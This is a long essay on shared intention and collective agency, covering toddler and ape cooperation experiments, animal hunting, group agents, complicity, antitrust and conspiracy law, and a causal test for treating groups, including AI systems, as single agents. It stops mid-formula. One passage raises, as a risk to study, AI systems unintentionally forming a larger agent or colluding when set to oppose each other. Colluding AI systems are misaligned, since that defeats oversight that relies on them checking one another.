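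Carpenter thinks toddlers do share goals, but points out a rival explanation. A child who only wants to see the block jump needs someone to hold the other side of the trampoline, so she might be using the adult as a "social tool". The results also don't favour Bratman's account over Butterfill's. A child who expects the toy to come out as a result of what she and her partner both do has good reason to prod him if he stops, even if she has no intentions about his intentions.

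Story has a third explanation, which would save the Shared Intention Thesis. He borrows Roth's idea that one person can act directly on another's intention. In this experiment, adults had designed the task, shown the child how it worked and invited her to take a role. Story suggests that the child took over the adult's intention that they get the toy out, which she could do without thinking about minds or deliberating about what to do.

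It is plausible that toddlers who play with adults rely on the adult's intention, but less so that toddlers who play with each other do. Warneken and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Brownell and Carriger in which one child had to work a spring-loaded handle while another grabbed the toys. Pairs of 24-month-olds managed this repeatedly, whereas 18-month-olds succeeded only by accident. Neither child in these pairs had a competent adult's intention to rely on, though one of them may have taken the lead.

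### Does a game bind the players?

Gräfenhain and colleagues, whose experiments Carpenter describes, tried to rule out the social tool explanation by using games that a child could play alone. In one game, pressing levers made toy rabbits hop up inside a box. In one condition, an adult invited the child to play, waited for her to agree and then played responsively with her. In the other, the adult just came over and started playing alongside her. In both conditions, the adult then stopped playing.

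When the adult stopped playing, most three-year-olds who had agreed to play with her waited for her or tried to bring her back, though they could easily have carried on alone. Most of those whose adult had only played alongside them carried on alone. Two-year-olds often waited or tried to bring the adult back in both conditions. Carpenter suggests they may see any play alongside someone as joint, or may simply prefer company.

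The adult had played more responsively with the children who agreed to play together, so the agreement itself might not have caused the difference. In a second experiment, with three- and four-year-olds, the adult played alongside the child in both conditions. In one, she had accepted the child's invitation to play, while in the other she had only announced that she would like to play. An assistant across the room then tempted the child away with a more attractive game. Children who had issued an invitation were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by telling the adult or handing her their tool.

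This looks like early evidence for Gilbert's view that an agreement to do something together creates obligations. But it also fits Bratman's view, since an invitation creates expectations too. The result resembles what adults said about the walkers on Fifth Avenue. The children behaved as if they should say something before they left, and nothing they did suggests they thought they needed permission. The conditions still differed in one small way, because the adult reminded the children who had invited her that they were playing together.

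### Apes and an interrupted tug-of-war

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that apes understand a lot about what others want and see, but lack *shared intentionality*, the skills and motivation to share goals and intentions with others. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* similarly contrasts great apes, which regulate how they pursue their own goals, with humans, who can also pursue a joint goal and regulate each other's behaviour as they do so.

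Influential evidence for this view comes from the experiment with the cylinder and the trampoline. Warneken and colleagues gave versions of the same tasks to three young chimpanzees, aged 33 to 51 months, with a familiar caretaker as their partner. The chimpanzees cooperated fairly well when there was food to get, but they had no interest in the trampoline. In 22 interruptions, none of them tried to communicate with the caretaker, and they mostly wandered off or tried to get the food alone.

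The earlier study's sample was tiny, and later work suggests that age may have mattered. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 23 apes. An adult ape is much stronger than a human, so it has to hold back for the game to continue. After a few pulls, the human let go and either faced the ape without moving or turned away.

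| Apes | Tried to restart the game at the first interruption | Tried at least once over all interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult chimpanzees | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Adult bonobos | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Infant bonobos | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The adults often handed the hose back or jerked it to and fro as if to start another round. The infants mostly touched or gestured to the human and rarely did anything related to the game. The infants were between two and a half and four and a half years old, about the same age as the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment. So those chimpanzees may have failed to re-engage their partner because they were young, not because chimpanzees can't. The adults' enthusiasm for a game with no food is also some evidence against Asarnow's suggestion that great apes might lack a taste for sociality.

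It's less clear that the apes felt committed to the game. Heesen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the apes signal to a motionless human when there has been no game, so some of the signals may have been general attempts to interact. The social tool explanation also applies, because the apes needed a partner to play tug-of-war. The adult chimpanzees tried to restart the game almost as often when the human had turned away (22 of 31 interruptions) as when she was facing them (21 of 27), although the researchers had expected her gaze to matter.

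Something similar is true of apes that resume an activity together. Two bonobos, Lisa and Vic, were grooming when they heard a noise and went to investigate. They then used looks and gestures to resume grooming in the same roles and on the same body parts. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* argues that this may show only that they liked grooming. A partner that kept going to its own disadvantage would be better evidence of a commitment. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* reports more cases of apes resuming activities, but it also accepts that such data can't establish whether the apes expect their intentions to match.

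### How apes begin and end what they do together

People rarely start or stop a joint activity without some preliminaries, such as a greeting or "I really have to go". Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, looked for similar behaviour in 1,242 episodes of play and grooming among captive apes. They counted an opening if the two apes looked at each other or signalled before they began, and a closing if at least one of them looked at the other or signalled before they parted.

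Bonobos had an opening in 90% of episodes and a closing in 92%, compared with 69% and 86% for chimpanzees. Some openings were quite elaborate. When a male bonobo called Kelele approached another male, Diwani, they looked at each other and Kelele sat down. Diwani stretched out a leg and offered his arm twice, Kelele jerked his head, Diwani offered the arm again, and Kelele began to groom it. This took about 40 seconds. Between David and Daniela, a male and female with a close bond, grooming started within three seconds, after just a glance.

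Bonobos tended to open and close joint actions more briefly with close companions, much as people are less formal with friends. Chimpanzees showed no such pattern, and rank made no clear difference in either species.

These exchanges resemble how Gilbert thinks people make a joint commitment, by openly expressing that they are ready. But an ape might also look at another to check that it's safe to approach, and Heesen and colleagues think that greater alertness around less familiar companions explains the bonobos' behaviour better than concern for those companions' feelings. They also defined closings generously, counting a look from one ape as enough. The apes took part in a mutual exchange before parting in only 51% of the bonobos' closings and 39% of the chimpanzees'. The study therefore shows that apes coordinate how they start and stop, but not that either ape thinks it owes the other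 anything.

Some philosophers would say that animals can act together without any such thought. Sebo, in *Can Animals Share Agency?*, argues that he and his dog Smoky share agency when they go for a walk, because each experiences the other as someone to walk with and is drawn to follow if the other turns. A neighbourhood cat that happens to be going the same way has no such experience of him. Smoky doesn't need to think about intentions, only to perceive Sebo this way. Sebo admits that this involves some speculation about Smoky's mind. A dog that looks back to check that its owner is still there may just be anxious not to lose him.

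### Hunting chimpanzees and simulated wolves

Group hunting is a leading candidate for joint action among wild animals. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire hunt monkeys high in the trees. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, in *Cooperative hunting roles among Taï chimpanzees* (2002), describes a division of labour in which a driver keeps the monkeys moving, chasers go after them, blockers close off escape routes, and an ambusher gets ahead to where the monkeys are likely to arrive. On his reading, the hunters take complementary roles in a single hunt and anticipate each other's movements.

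Tomasello and his colleagues prefer the simpler reading that, once one chimpanzee starts to chase a monkey, each of the others goes to whatever free position gives it the best chance of a catch. The hunters would then be engaged in strategic interaction, and "ambusher" would be an observer's name for the chimpanzee that happened to get in front. Boesch can point out that some hunters do work that mainly helps others make the kill. But he also reports that hunters get more of the meat than bystanders do, so this work may be in their own interest.

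Gilby and colleagues (2015), in *'Impact hunters' catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities*, offer an explanation of why group hunts happen. In two East African communities, hunts were more likely when particular males were present. These males seem willing to attack first, which scatters the monkeys and makes it easier for others to catch one. The others can then join in for their own benefit, without a common plan or collective goal. This explanation may not apply at Taï, where the forest is different and Boesch describes much closer coordination.

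Blomberg's *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* looks for a middle ground between fully joint and merely parallel action. Roughly, chimpanzees hunting a monkey might all pursue its capture and adjust to one another without common knowledge of what they are doing. They would then be more than competitors chasing the same animal, but they wouldn't need the intentions about intentions that Bratman describes. Watching where the hunters go is unlikely to settle which description is right, because a chimpanzee that wants the group to catch the monkey and one that wants to catch it alone may often choose the same branch.

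Muro and colleagues (2011), in *Wolf-pack (Canis lupus) hunting strategies emerge from simple rules in computational simulations*, show how little an impressive formation may require. Each simulated wolf follows two rules:

- Move towards the prey until you reach a minimum safe distance from it.
- Once you are that close, move away from the other wolves that are also near the safe distance.

The first rule brings the wolves onto a ring around the prey, and the second spreads them out along it. Five wolves would tend to end up about 72 degrees apart. The wolves have no leader and send no signals. None of them represents the ring, and each responds only to where the prey and the other wolves are.

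The simulation shows that encirclement alone is poor evidence of a shared intention or of a plan in any wolf's mind, though it doesn't show that real wolves follow these rules. The simulated wolves don't share a goal in Butterfill's 2012 sense either, because they expect nothing of one another. On the Collective Goal Account, real wolves that moved this way could still count as acting jointly if the rules coordinate their movements in a way that would normally bring down the prey.

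## Groups of people: shared goals, responsibility and law

The simulated wolves surround their prey although no wolf is trying to surround it. People often describe human groups in similar terms, saying that a crowd wanted blood or that an industry wants weaker rules. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs distinguishes three things such a sentence might mean. It might summarise what each member wants, describe something the members want or do jointly, or treat the group as an agent in its own right.

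Suppose ten companies fish the same lake, and someone says that the companies want the fish stocks to recover. This may be true simply because each company wants it. They may still keep overfishing, because each would like the others to cut back instead.

Suppose a regulator sets quotas that would normally let the stocks recover, and the companies keep to them only to avoid fines. On Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account, recovery could be a collective goal of their actions, even if none of them cares about it. Or the companies might belong to an association with its own rules for making decisions, and the association might want the stocks to recover although most of its members don't.

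Roelofs's middle category is narrower than Butterfill and Sinigaglia's. He thinks people jointly want something only if all or most of them want it individually, so the companies that merely fear fines wouldn't qualify. They also have to be in a position to act on the wish together, and he describes three things that might prevent this:

- They may not know that they agree. Five friends would each like to go to a bar together, but nobody suggests it, so they all stay at home.
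- They may be unable to settle on one way of doing it, like two people who want to meet but can't communicate to choose a place.
- Each may want the result but be unwilling to pay her share of the cost, like the fishing companies before the quotas.

The three claims therefore need different evidence. Asking the members what they want can show that each has a goal, but not that anything directs their actions towards it collectively. Some researchers use statistics to test for group goals from behaviour alone. Showing that the group is an agent would require evidence that it has goals and judgments of its own and acts on them.

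### A court that disagrees with its judges

List and Pettit think some groups meet the same standards of agency as individuals. Such a group represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both in a reasonably rational way. One argument for this view starts from a puzzle about voting that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. By law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke its terms.

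| | Was the contract valid? | Did she break its terms? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By separate votes of two to one, the judges hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke its terms, and that she isn't liable. These majority views are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent.

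The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability. The defendant would then win, but the court couldn't give a reason that most of its judges accept, because most of them think the contract was valid and most think she broke it. Alternatively, the judges could vote on those two questions and apply the law to the results. She would then lose, although two of the three judges think she should win.

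A group that votes separately on three premises can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different test, so all three are against taking it. But the train passes every test by two votes to one, so if they follow those votes, they will all take it.

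Pettit argues that a group that decides in this way over a long period has a mind of its own. Its earlier judgments constrain its later ones, as an individual's do, and its conclusions can't be inferred from its members' views on the same question. If one person dictated everything the group did, or if its attitudes only summarised its members' attitudes, there would be no reason to think it had a mind.

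The judges don't need to share an intention in Bratman's sense to reach this verdict. If the court finds the defendant liable, it overrules B and C, who would both have found her not liable. One could reply that the judges share a more general intention, to decide cases by voting on the premises. The encyclopedia entry raises a similar objection to Pettit. If each member is trying to keep the group's judgments consistent, the members' own aims may explain the group's rationality, and we may not need to suppose that the group has a mind.

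Some courts might work like that, but the procedure doesn't require it. Suppose the judges live in different cities and never meet. Each fills in a form with two questions because she is paid to, and a clerk works out the verdict. The judges don't have to care what happens to the forms, or intend anything to happen through one another's intentions. In a similar example from the encyclopedia entry, a graduate student's physics research is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. He is part of the country and his work serves its goal, but he only wants a career and enough money for his mortgage.

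A group agent can therefore exist without a shared intention, just as Karl and Rosa can share an intention without forming a group agent. An argument from "the company wants it" to "the employees share an intention to do it", or the other way round, needs a further premise.

### Who shares the blame?

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, even if their own contributions made no difference. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had been absent. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, each airman could say he was accountable for almost nothing. Kutz rejects this excuse because each airman had a participatory intention.

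Salomone-Sehr doesn't think that people need a shared intention to act together, so on his account more people count as taking part in wrongs. One of them may be a wife who does most of the housework while her husband pursues a career. She might even feel complicit in the arrangement. Salomone-Sehr says that treating the arrangement as something the couple do together explains why it makes sense to ask whether she, as well as her husband, is complicit. He leaves open whether she would be right to feel complicit.

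Kutz's principle doesn't obviously imply that she is complicit. When she cooks or collects the children from school, she intends to contribute to running a household, but she need not intend to contribute to an arrangement that keeps her from having a career. The same may be true of her husband, who may never have thought about the arrangement. If he is more to blame, as seems plausible, their intentions to participate don't explain why. A better explanation is that he gains from the arrangement and could change it with less sacrifice than she could.

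People who are coerced can also take part in a joint activity without being to blame for it. On Salomone-Sehr's view, the prisoners who built the bridge over the River Kwai built it together with the troops who threatened them. Most people would excuse the prisoners because of the threats, but an excuse doesn't imply that they took no part. Gilbert goes further and holds that people coerced into a joint activity still owe it to their partners to do their share. She says this isn't a moral obligation, but it is hard to see what claim the troops could have on the prisoners' work.

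Ignorance can excuse people too. Suppose a courier delivers a parcel that, unknown to her, contains part of a bomb. She does what the bombers' plan specifies, and does so because of their plan, so Salomone-Sehr's analysis seems to imply that she acts together with them. Yet she is blameless unless she ought to have suspected something. Heavy coffee drinkers who know about the damage to water supplies may each deserve some blame, although Salomone-Sehr denies that they act together.

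Group agents raise a different problem. If the three colleagues' train crashes because it was unsafe, each can truthfully say that he was against taking it. A company could likewise make a harmful decision that every director opposed. Pettit has argued that we should hold the group itself responsible, as well as any members who are at fault. Otherwise, people could arrange their decisions so that nobody was ever to blame. The opposite risk is that directors will use the company to avoid blame, when they may have chosen the procedure and could have foreseen its result.

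### Why American antitrust law requires an agreement

Rachar's price-fixers made the same trades as the ordinary traders. Courts have to tell such groups apart, usually without knowing what anyone was thinking. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. It doesn't cover companies that restrict competition independently, even if they all do so in the same way.

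The US Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) concerned the Crest, a modern cinema about six miles from downtown Baltimore. Its owner asked each of the big film distributors for newly released films. They all refused and kept supplying them only to eight downtown cinemas. They gave much the same reasons, including that the Crest drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's. Courts had already found that the same distributors had conspired over new releases elsewhere.

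The jury still decided in the distributors' favour, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court said the crucial question was whether the refusals came from independent decisions or from an agreement, "tacit or express". A jury may treat parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but it doesn't prove one and isn't an offence in itself.

In the US Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued four regional companies that allegedly controlled at least 90% of local telephone service. The subscribers said that the companies had obstructed new competitors in similar ways and kept out of each other's territories. They also quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in another company's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed before the costly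 stage of gathering evidence, because a complaint has to include facts that suggest an agreement and these facts were merely consistent with one.

The Court's reason was that parallel conduct is ambiguous. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both charge $1.50 a litre. One raises its price to $1.60 in the morning, knowing it can go back to $1.50 by noon if the other doesn't follow. The other sees that if it stays at $1.50, the first will soon come back down, so it goes up to $1.60 too. Drivers pay more, but neither station has promised anything. This is *conscious parallelism*, in which each firm takes into account how its rivals will respond, and the Court says it is "not in itself unlawful". It would also be hard to prohibit, because a judge can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore its rival's price.

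*Plus factors* are additional facts that make independent action a less likely explanation. Courts often ask whether each firm had a legitimate business reason of its own for what it did. Suppose two furniture makers print their prices in catalogues once a year. In the same week, with no change in costs, both publish prices that are 20% higher. A firm that did this alone would lose customers for a year, so each seems to have known what the other was going to do. In *Twombly*, both sides accepted that complex and unprecedented price changes, made by several competitors at the same time for no other apparent reason, would support an inference of conspiracy.

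Firms can form a conspiracy without meeting or signing anything. In the US Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator in Texas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on cinemas that showed films later. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that the others had received the same proposal. The Court held that competitors form a conspiracy if they accept an invitation to join such a plan, knowing that it calls for concerted action.

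This resembles Gilbert's account, on which people make a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to make it. A company that joins a price-fixing ring and then secretly undercuts it has still made an agreement, much as Marta and José are still committed to walking to the bank while each secretly plans to give up. Bratman's account fits less well, because a company that means to undercut the others no longer intends that they hold the price together. However, Gilbert also holds that the parties owe it to each other to do their parts, whereas no court would order a company to keep a promise to fix prices.

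American law also differs from Salomone-Sehr on what counts as acting together. The price of $1.60 resembles the speed of his subway passengers, since nobody planned it and departing from it has a disadvantage. If keeping prices up counts as a common purpose, his analysis seems to imply that the two stations are keeping them up together, whereas the law treats them as acting separately and adjusting to each other.

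### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement.

In that case, the only five companies with mobile networks in the Netherlands met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers who sold subscriptions. Confidential information came up at the meeting. The Court's press release, *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009), explains that one meeting can be enough if it allows the companies to take account of what they learn from each other. The companies must also act on the market afterwards, and the contact must have influenced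 what they do. But courts presume this influence if a company stays in the market, so the company has to prove that the contact made no difference.

European competition law doesn't prohibit conscious parallelism either. The European Court of Justice says firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. But they may not use direct or indirect contact to influence competitors or reveal their own plans, if the aim or effect of that contact is to distort normal competition. In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), a case about wood pulp, the Court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. The two petrol stations would probably not be breaking European law.

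American and European competition law differ in what kind of contact between companies is enough for a violation. American law also covers tacit agreements, but it requires some sort of "meeting of the minds". In Europe, it can be enough that one company reveals its plans and another listens. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) says that a company that receives sensitive information from a competitor is presumed to use it, unless it takes active steps such as refusing the information or reporting it to the authorities.

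A concerted practice is closer to Butterfill's shared goal than to a shared intention, because contact coordinates the companies by leading each to expect certain conduct from the others. The requirement that the contact influence their later conduct also resembles Salomone-Sehr's condition that the plan help explain why people conform to it, although Salomone-Sehr would want evidence of this influence, whereas European courts presume it. Unlike either philosopher, the law requires contact. Without that requirement, it would have to prohibit many firms from responding sensibly to the market, but the requirement leaves a gap if pricing software learns to keep prices high without any communication.

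### When executives agree in public

A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 raises the question of whether public statements can amount to an agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four of the companies' chatbot subscribers accuse them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing progress for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to an agreement to do so, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. No court had ruled on the case when Huamani reported it, one day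 after it was filed.

Unlike the subscribers in *Twombly*, the plaintiffs have a proposal addressed to competitors and replies that welcomed it. That makes the case look a little like *Interstate Circuit*. But a company can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow down itself. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, which suggests he thought any agreement was still to be negotiated. However, the Los Angeles Times' 2026 version of the report quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. The plaintiffs may see this as a sign that the companies meant to go ahead, though safety work need not involve slowing down.

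The complaint also cites a statement from July 2026 in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This could support the complaint, because it suggests the companies had a motive to agree, since none of them wants to slow down alone. But it could also help the companies, because it describes Roelofs's third obstacle, in which everyone may want a result and still not act together because nobody will bear the burden alone. On Gilbert's account, the question would be whether the executives expressed readiness to be committed with the others or only approval of the idea. If a court found an agreement, it would still have to decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrained trade.

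European law might treat public statements differently. In the wood pulp case, the Court held that announcing prices to customers wasn't in itself a concerted practice, because a firm that announces its prices can't be sure what the others will do. But according to HSF Kramer's summary, a public announcement can still break the rules if companies use it to signal their plans to competitors, and an important question is whether the announcement benefits consumers.

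### Criminal conspiracy

Criminal conspiracy is, roughly, an agreement between people to commit a crime. Many American statutes also require someone to take a step towards carrying it out. The crime itself need not happen, which is an important difference from joint action. For example, people can be guilty of conspiring to rob a bank they never rob.

Courts can infer the agreement from what people do, as in antitrust law. According to a passage from *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), reprinted in Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a conspiracy requires no formal agreement and may be found in a "course of dealings" as well as in an exchange of words. The acts that carry it out may be innocent in themselves.

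Some American states also allow a conviction for conspiring with an undercover officer who only pretended to agree. The convicted person's state of mind resembles Searle's we-intention, which someone can have even if nobody else is taking part. Federal law generally requires at least two people who genuinely agree, which is closer to Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts. But to convict people who agree on a crime, a court doesn't have to check that their intentions interlock or that they would help each other if something went wrong.

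Conspirators may also be liable for crimes that their partners commit. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for tax offences that his brother Walter had committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. Under the *Pinkerton* rule, a conspirator can be guilty of a partner's crime if the crime furthered the conspiracy and was reasonably foreseeable. The rule goes further than Kutz's principle, under which people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, because Daniel took no part in the offences themselves.

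## Testing from behaviour whether a group pursues one goal

Rachar's ordinary traders and price-fixers make the same trades, but they would probably react differently if a large new seller entered the market. The ordinary traders would let the price fall, whereas the price-fixers would try to hold it where it was. So an observer who can't find out what a group's members intend may still learn something about whether they pursue one goal by changing their circumstances and watching what they do.

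In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this idea into a formal test. A group counts as one agent if a model that treats it as one agent correctly predicts how it reacts to interventions. The test does not depend on whether the members have shared intentions or joint commitments. Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly worried that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has, but the definition applies to any group.

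### Modelling two agents as one

The test compares two models of the same system. The more detailed one is a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. It also shows how each participant's strategy depends on the rest of the system, including the other participants' strategies. An *intervention* sets part of the system to a new value and lets everything else adjust, as when a government taxes one company and its competitors respond.

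An *abstraction* is a simpler model of a system, together with a translation from the detailed model. It is valid if its predictions stay correct under interventions. For example, working out the effects of a tax in the detailed model and then translating them must give the same result as translating the tax and then working out its effects in the simpler model. If a valid abstraction replaces a group of agents with a single agent that always does what is best for some goal, the group counts as an agent with that goal.

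Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with *actor-critic* systems, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses whichever action has the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the system as a whole seems to.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Turning left leads to a warm room 30% of the time and a cold room otherwise, while turning right leads to the warm room 80% of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the warm room and 0.2 in the cold one. An accurate critic predicts 0.41 for left (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 0.76 for right, so the actor turns right. Swapping the rewards between the rooms changes the accurate predictions to 0.69 and 0.34, so the actor turns left. A single agent that wanted the reward and knew the odds would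 make the same choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all such odds in a one-step system like this. Earlier researchers had suggested treating actor and critic as one agent but hadn't justified it. The justification matters because a standard way of reading incentives off such diagrams implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in, although the system as a whole clearly does.

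Without a further condition, everything would count as an agent. A stone, for example, could be described as an agent that is equally satisfied with every outcome. That description is never wrong, because it fits anything the stone might do. A *non-trivial* agent must therefore change its policy, meaning how it responds to what it observes, in at least some circumstances. A thermostat doesn't qualify, since it would still switch the heater on in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to blow cold air.

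Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group whose members all have fixed policies can't form a non-trivial agent, provided that the translation preserves every detail of what the group responds to and that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model. The simulated wolves that surround their prey follow the same two rules whatever happens, so under those conditions the pack isn't an agent in this sense. Real wolves that moved this way could still be acting jointly according to the Collective Goal Account. The researchers suggest that such results might help show that AI systems assigned to argue against each other are not colluding.

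### Treating a country as one polluter

The researchers' larger example concerns countries that decide how much to pollute. In the simpler model, each country has the utility

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where q is its own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A represents the benefit of polluting, B makes each further unit less beneficial, and D represents the harm from total pollution. If each country does what is best for it given what the others do, it pollutes

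q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Adding this up over all the countries gives the total:

Q = ½ Σ(A/B) / (1 + Σ(D/B)).

Suppose two countries each have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5. Total pollution is then ½ × 8 / 2 = 2, and each country pollutes 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a tax reduces A to 2 in the first country, the total falls to ½ × 6 / 2 = 1.5. The first country now pollutes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the second pollutes 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The second country has the same A, B and D as before, but it pollutes more because an extra unit of pollution does less harm when the total is lower.

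In the detailed model, only citizens have preferences. Suppose the first country has two citizens with the same kind of utility. One has a benefit of A = 3 and the other A = 1, and both have B = 0.5 and D = 0.25. Their utilities sum to one with A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5. If the country always chooses the pollution level that maximises this total, it behaves exactly like the single agent above, although neither citizen has that agent's preferences.

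Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. They reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts and calculated how much each country would pollute under three voting methods. Then they trained a neural network to translate each change in the citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They tested the resulting predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that assumed pollution would not change.

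| How each country decides | Error when the model treats countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG voting: citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting: each citizen votes for a level, and the middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

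The errors are averages, summed over the five countries. VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) voting uses payments to make it best for each citizen to vote honestly. It maximises the citizens' total utility, so each country acts exactly like a single agent, and the small error comes from imperfect training. Median voting doesn't guarantee that countries act like single agents, but the predictions were nearly as good.

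Treating countries as agents failed under random dictatorship, where a country's goal changes with every draw. If the same citizen always decided, her country would easily pass the test, since its goal would be hers. Pettit, by contrast, sees no reason to credit a group with a mind of its own if one person dictates everything it does. Passing this test doesn't show that a group's goal differs from those of all its members.

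The low errors are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the formula for q can be rearranged as A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q), so some value of A/B will reproduce any levels of pollution. For example, it would have been bizarre if the two countries had polluted 2 and 0 after the tax in the first country, but the model would fit those levels perfectly if A had risen to 6 in the first country and fallen to 2 in the second.

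The network could make adjustments like this because it could choose a new value for every country after every intervention. In principle, it could fit any voting method that always gives the same result for the same preferences. The simulation therefore shows that pollution was predictable from the citizens' preferences, but it does not clearly show that the countries were pursuing goals.

A stricter test would allow a tax in one country to change only that country's A. This would rule out the bizarre case, because a second country with A still at 4 should pollute 1, not 0, when the total is 2. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and think that restrictions on the translation should depend on the context.

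### Having a common goal without being one agent

Two people can want the same thing and still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the Hi-Lo game. Ann and Bob each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. If each does what is best given the other's choice, they may end up at either High or Low. A single agent choosing for both would always pick High, so the one-agent model makes the wrong prediction.

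The pair would pass if each chose assuming that the other would adapt. They would presumably also pass if they reasoned as a team, since "What should we do?" has only one best answer here. So whether a pair counts as one agent depends on both what its members want and how they reason.

Economists face a similar problem with households. If a consistent shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shouldn't later choose the second when the first is cheaper. *It's complicated* (2026) applies a requirement of this kind to single people's purchases but a different, "collective" one to couples'. The requirements differ because two consistent people can make inconsistent choices together, as *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) points out about spending over time.

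Suppose Mia and Theo give their preferences equal weight. Mia values money next year as much as money now, but for Theo its value halves with each year of delay. On average, money in one year is worth 0.75 of its present value to them, and money in two years 0.625. They would take £10 now over £13 in a year, because 13 × 0.75 is only 9.75. But they would choose £13 in two years over £10 in one, because 8.125 is more than 7.5. After the first year, they will want to switch to the £10. A single consistent person would not do this, but the switch doesn't show that Mia and Theo aren't deciding together.

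### Ten guessers and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs of coordination among ten copies of a language model playing a guessing game. In each round, every player guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The players learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

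Suppose the hidden number is 127. If all ten players guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. Players who all follow the same strategy can go back and forth between these totals forever. To reach 127, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 13 and three guessing 12.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, mainly using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The plain prompt described the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each player a character, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the characters and told players to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

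The analysis relies on a distinction between three kinds of information, which Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in more detail in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Information is *redundant* if each of several sources provides it, as when two thermometers in a room show the same temperature. It is *unique* if only one source provides it. It is *synergistic* if the sources provide it only when taken together. For instance, two people walking towards each other on a narrow pavement each dodge left or right at random. An onlooker learns nothing about whether they will collide from one person's step alone, but can work it out from both steps together.

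Riedl's main test asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. The score is

I(group error now; next group error) − Σ I(one player's guess now; next group error),

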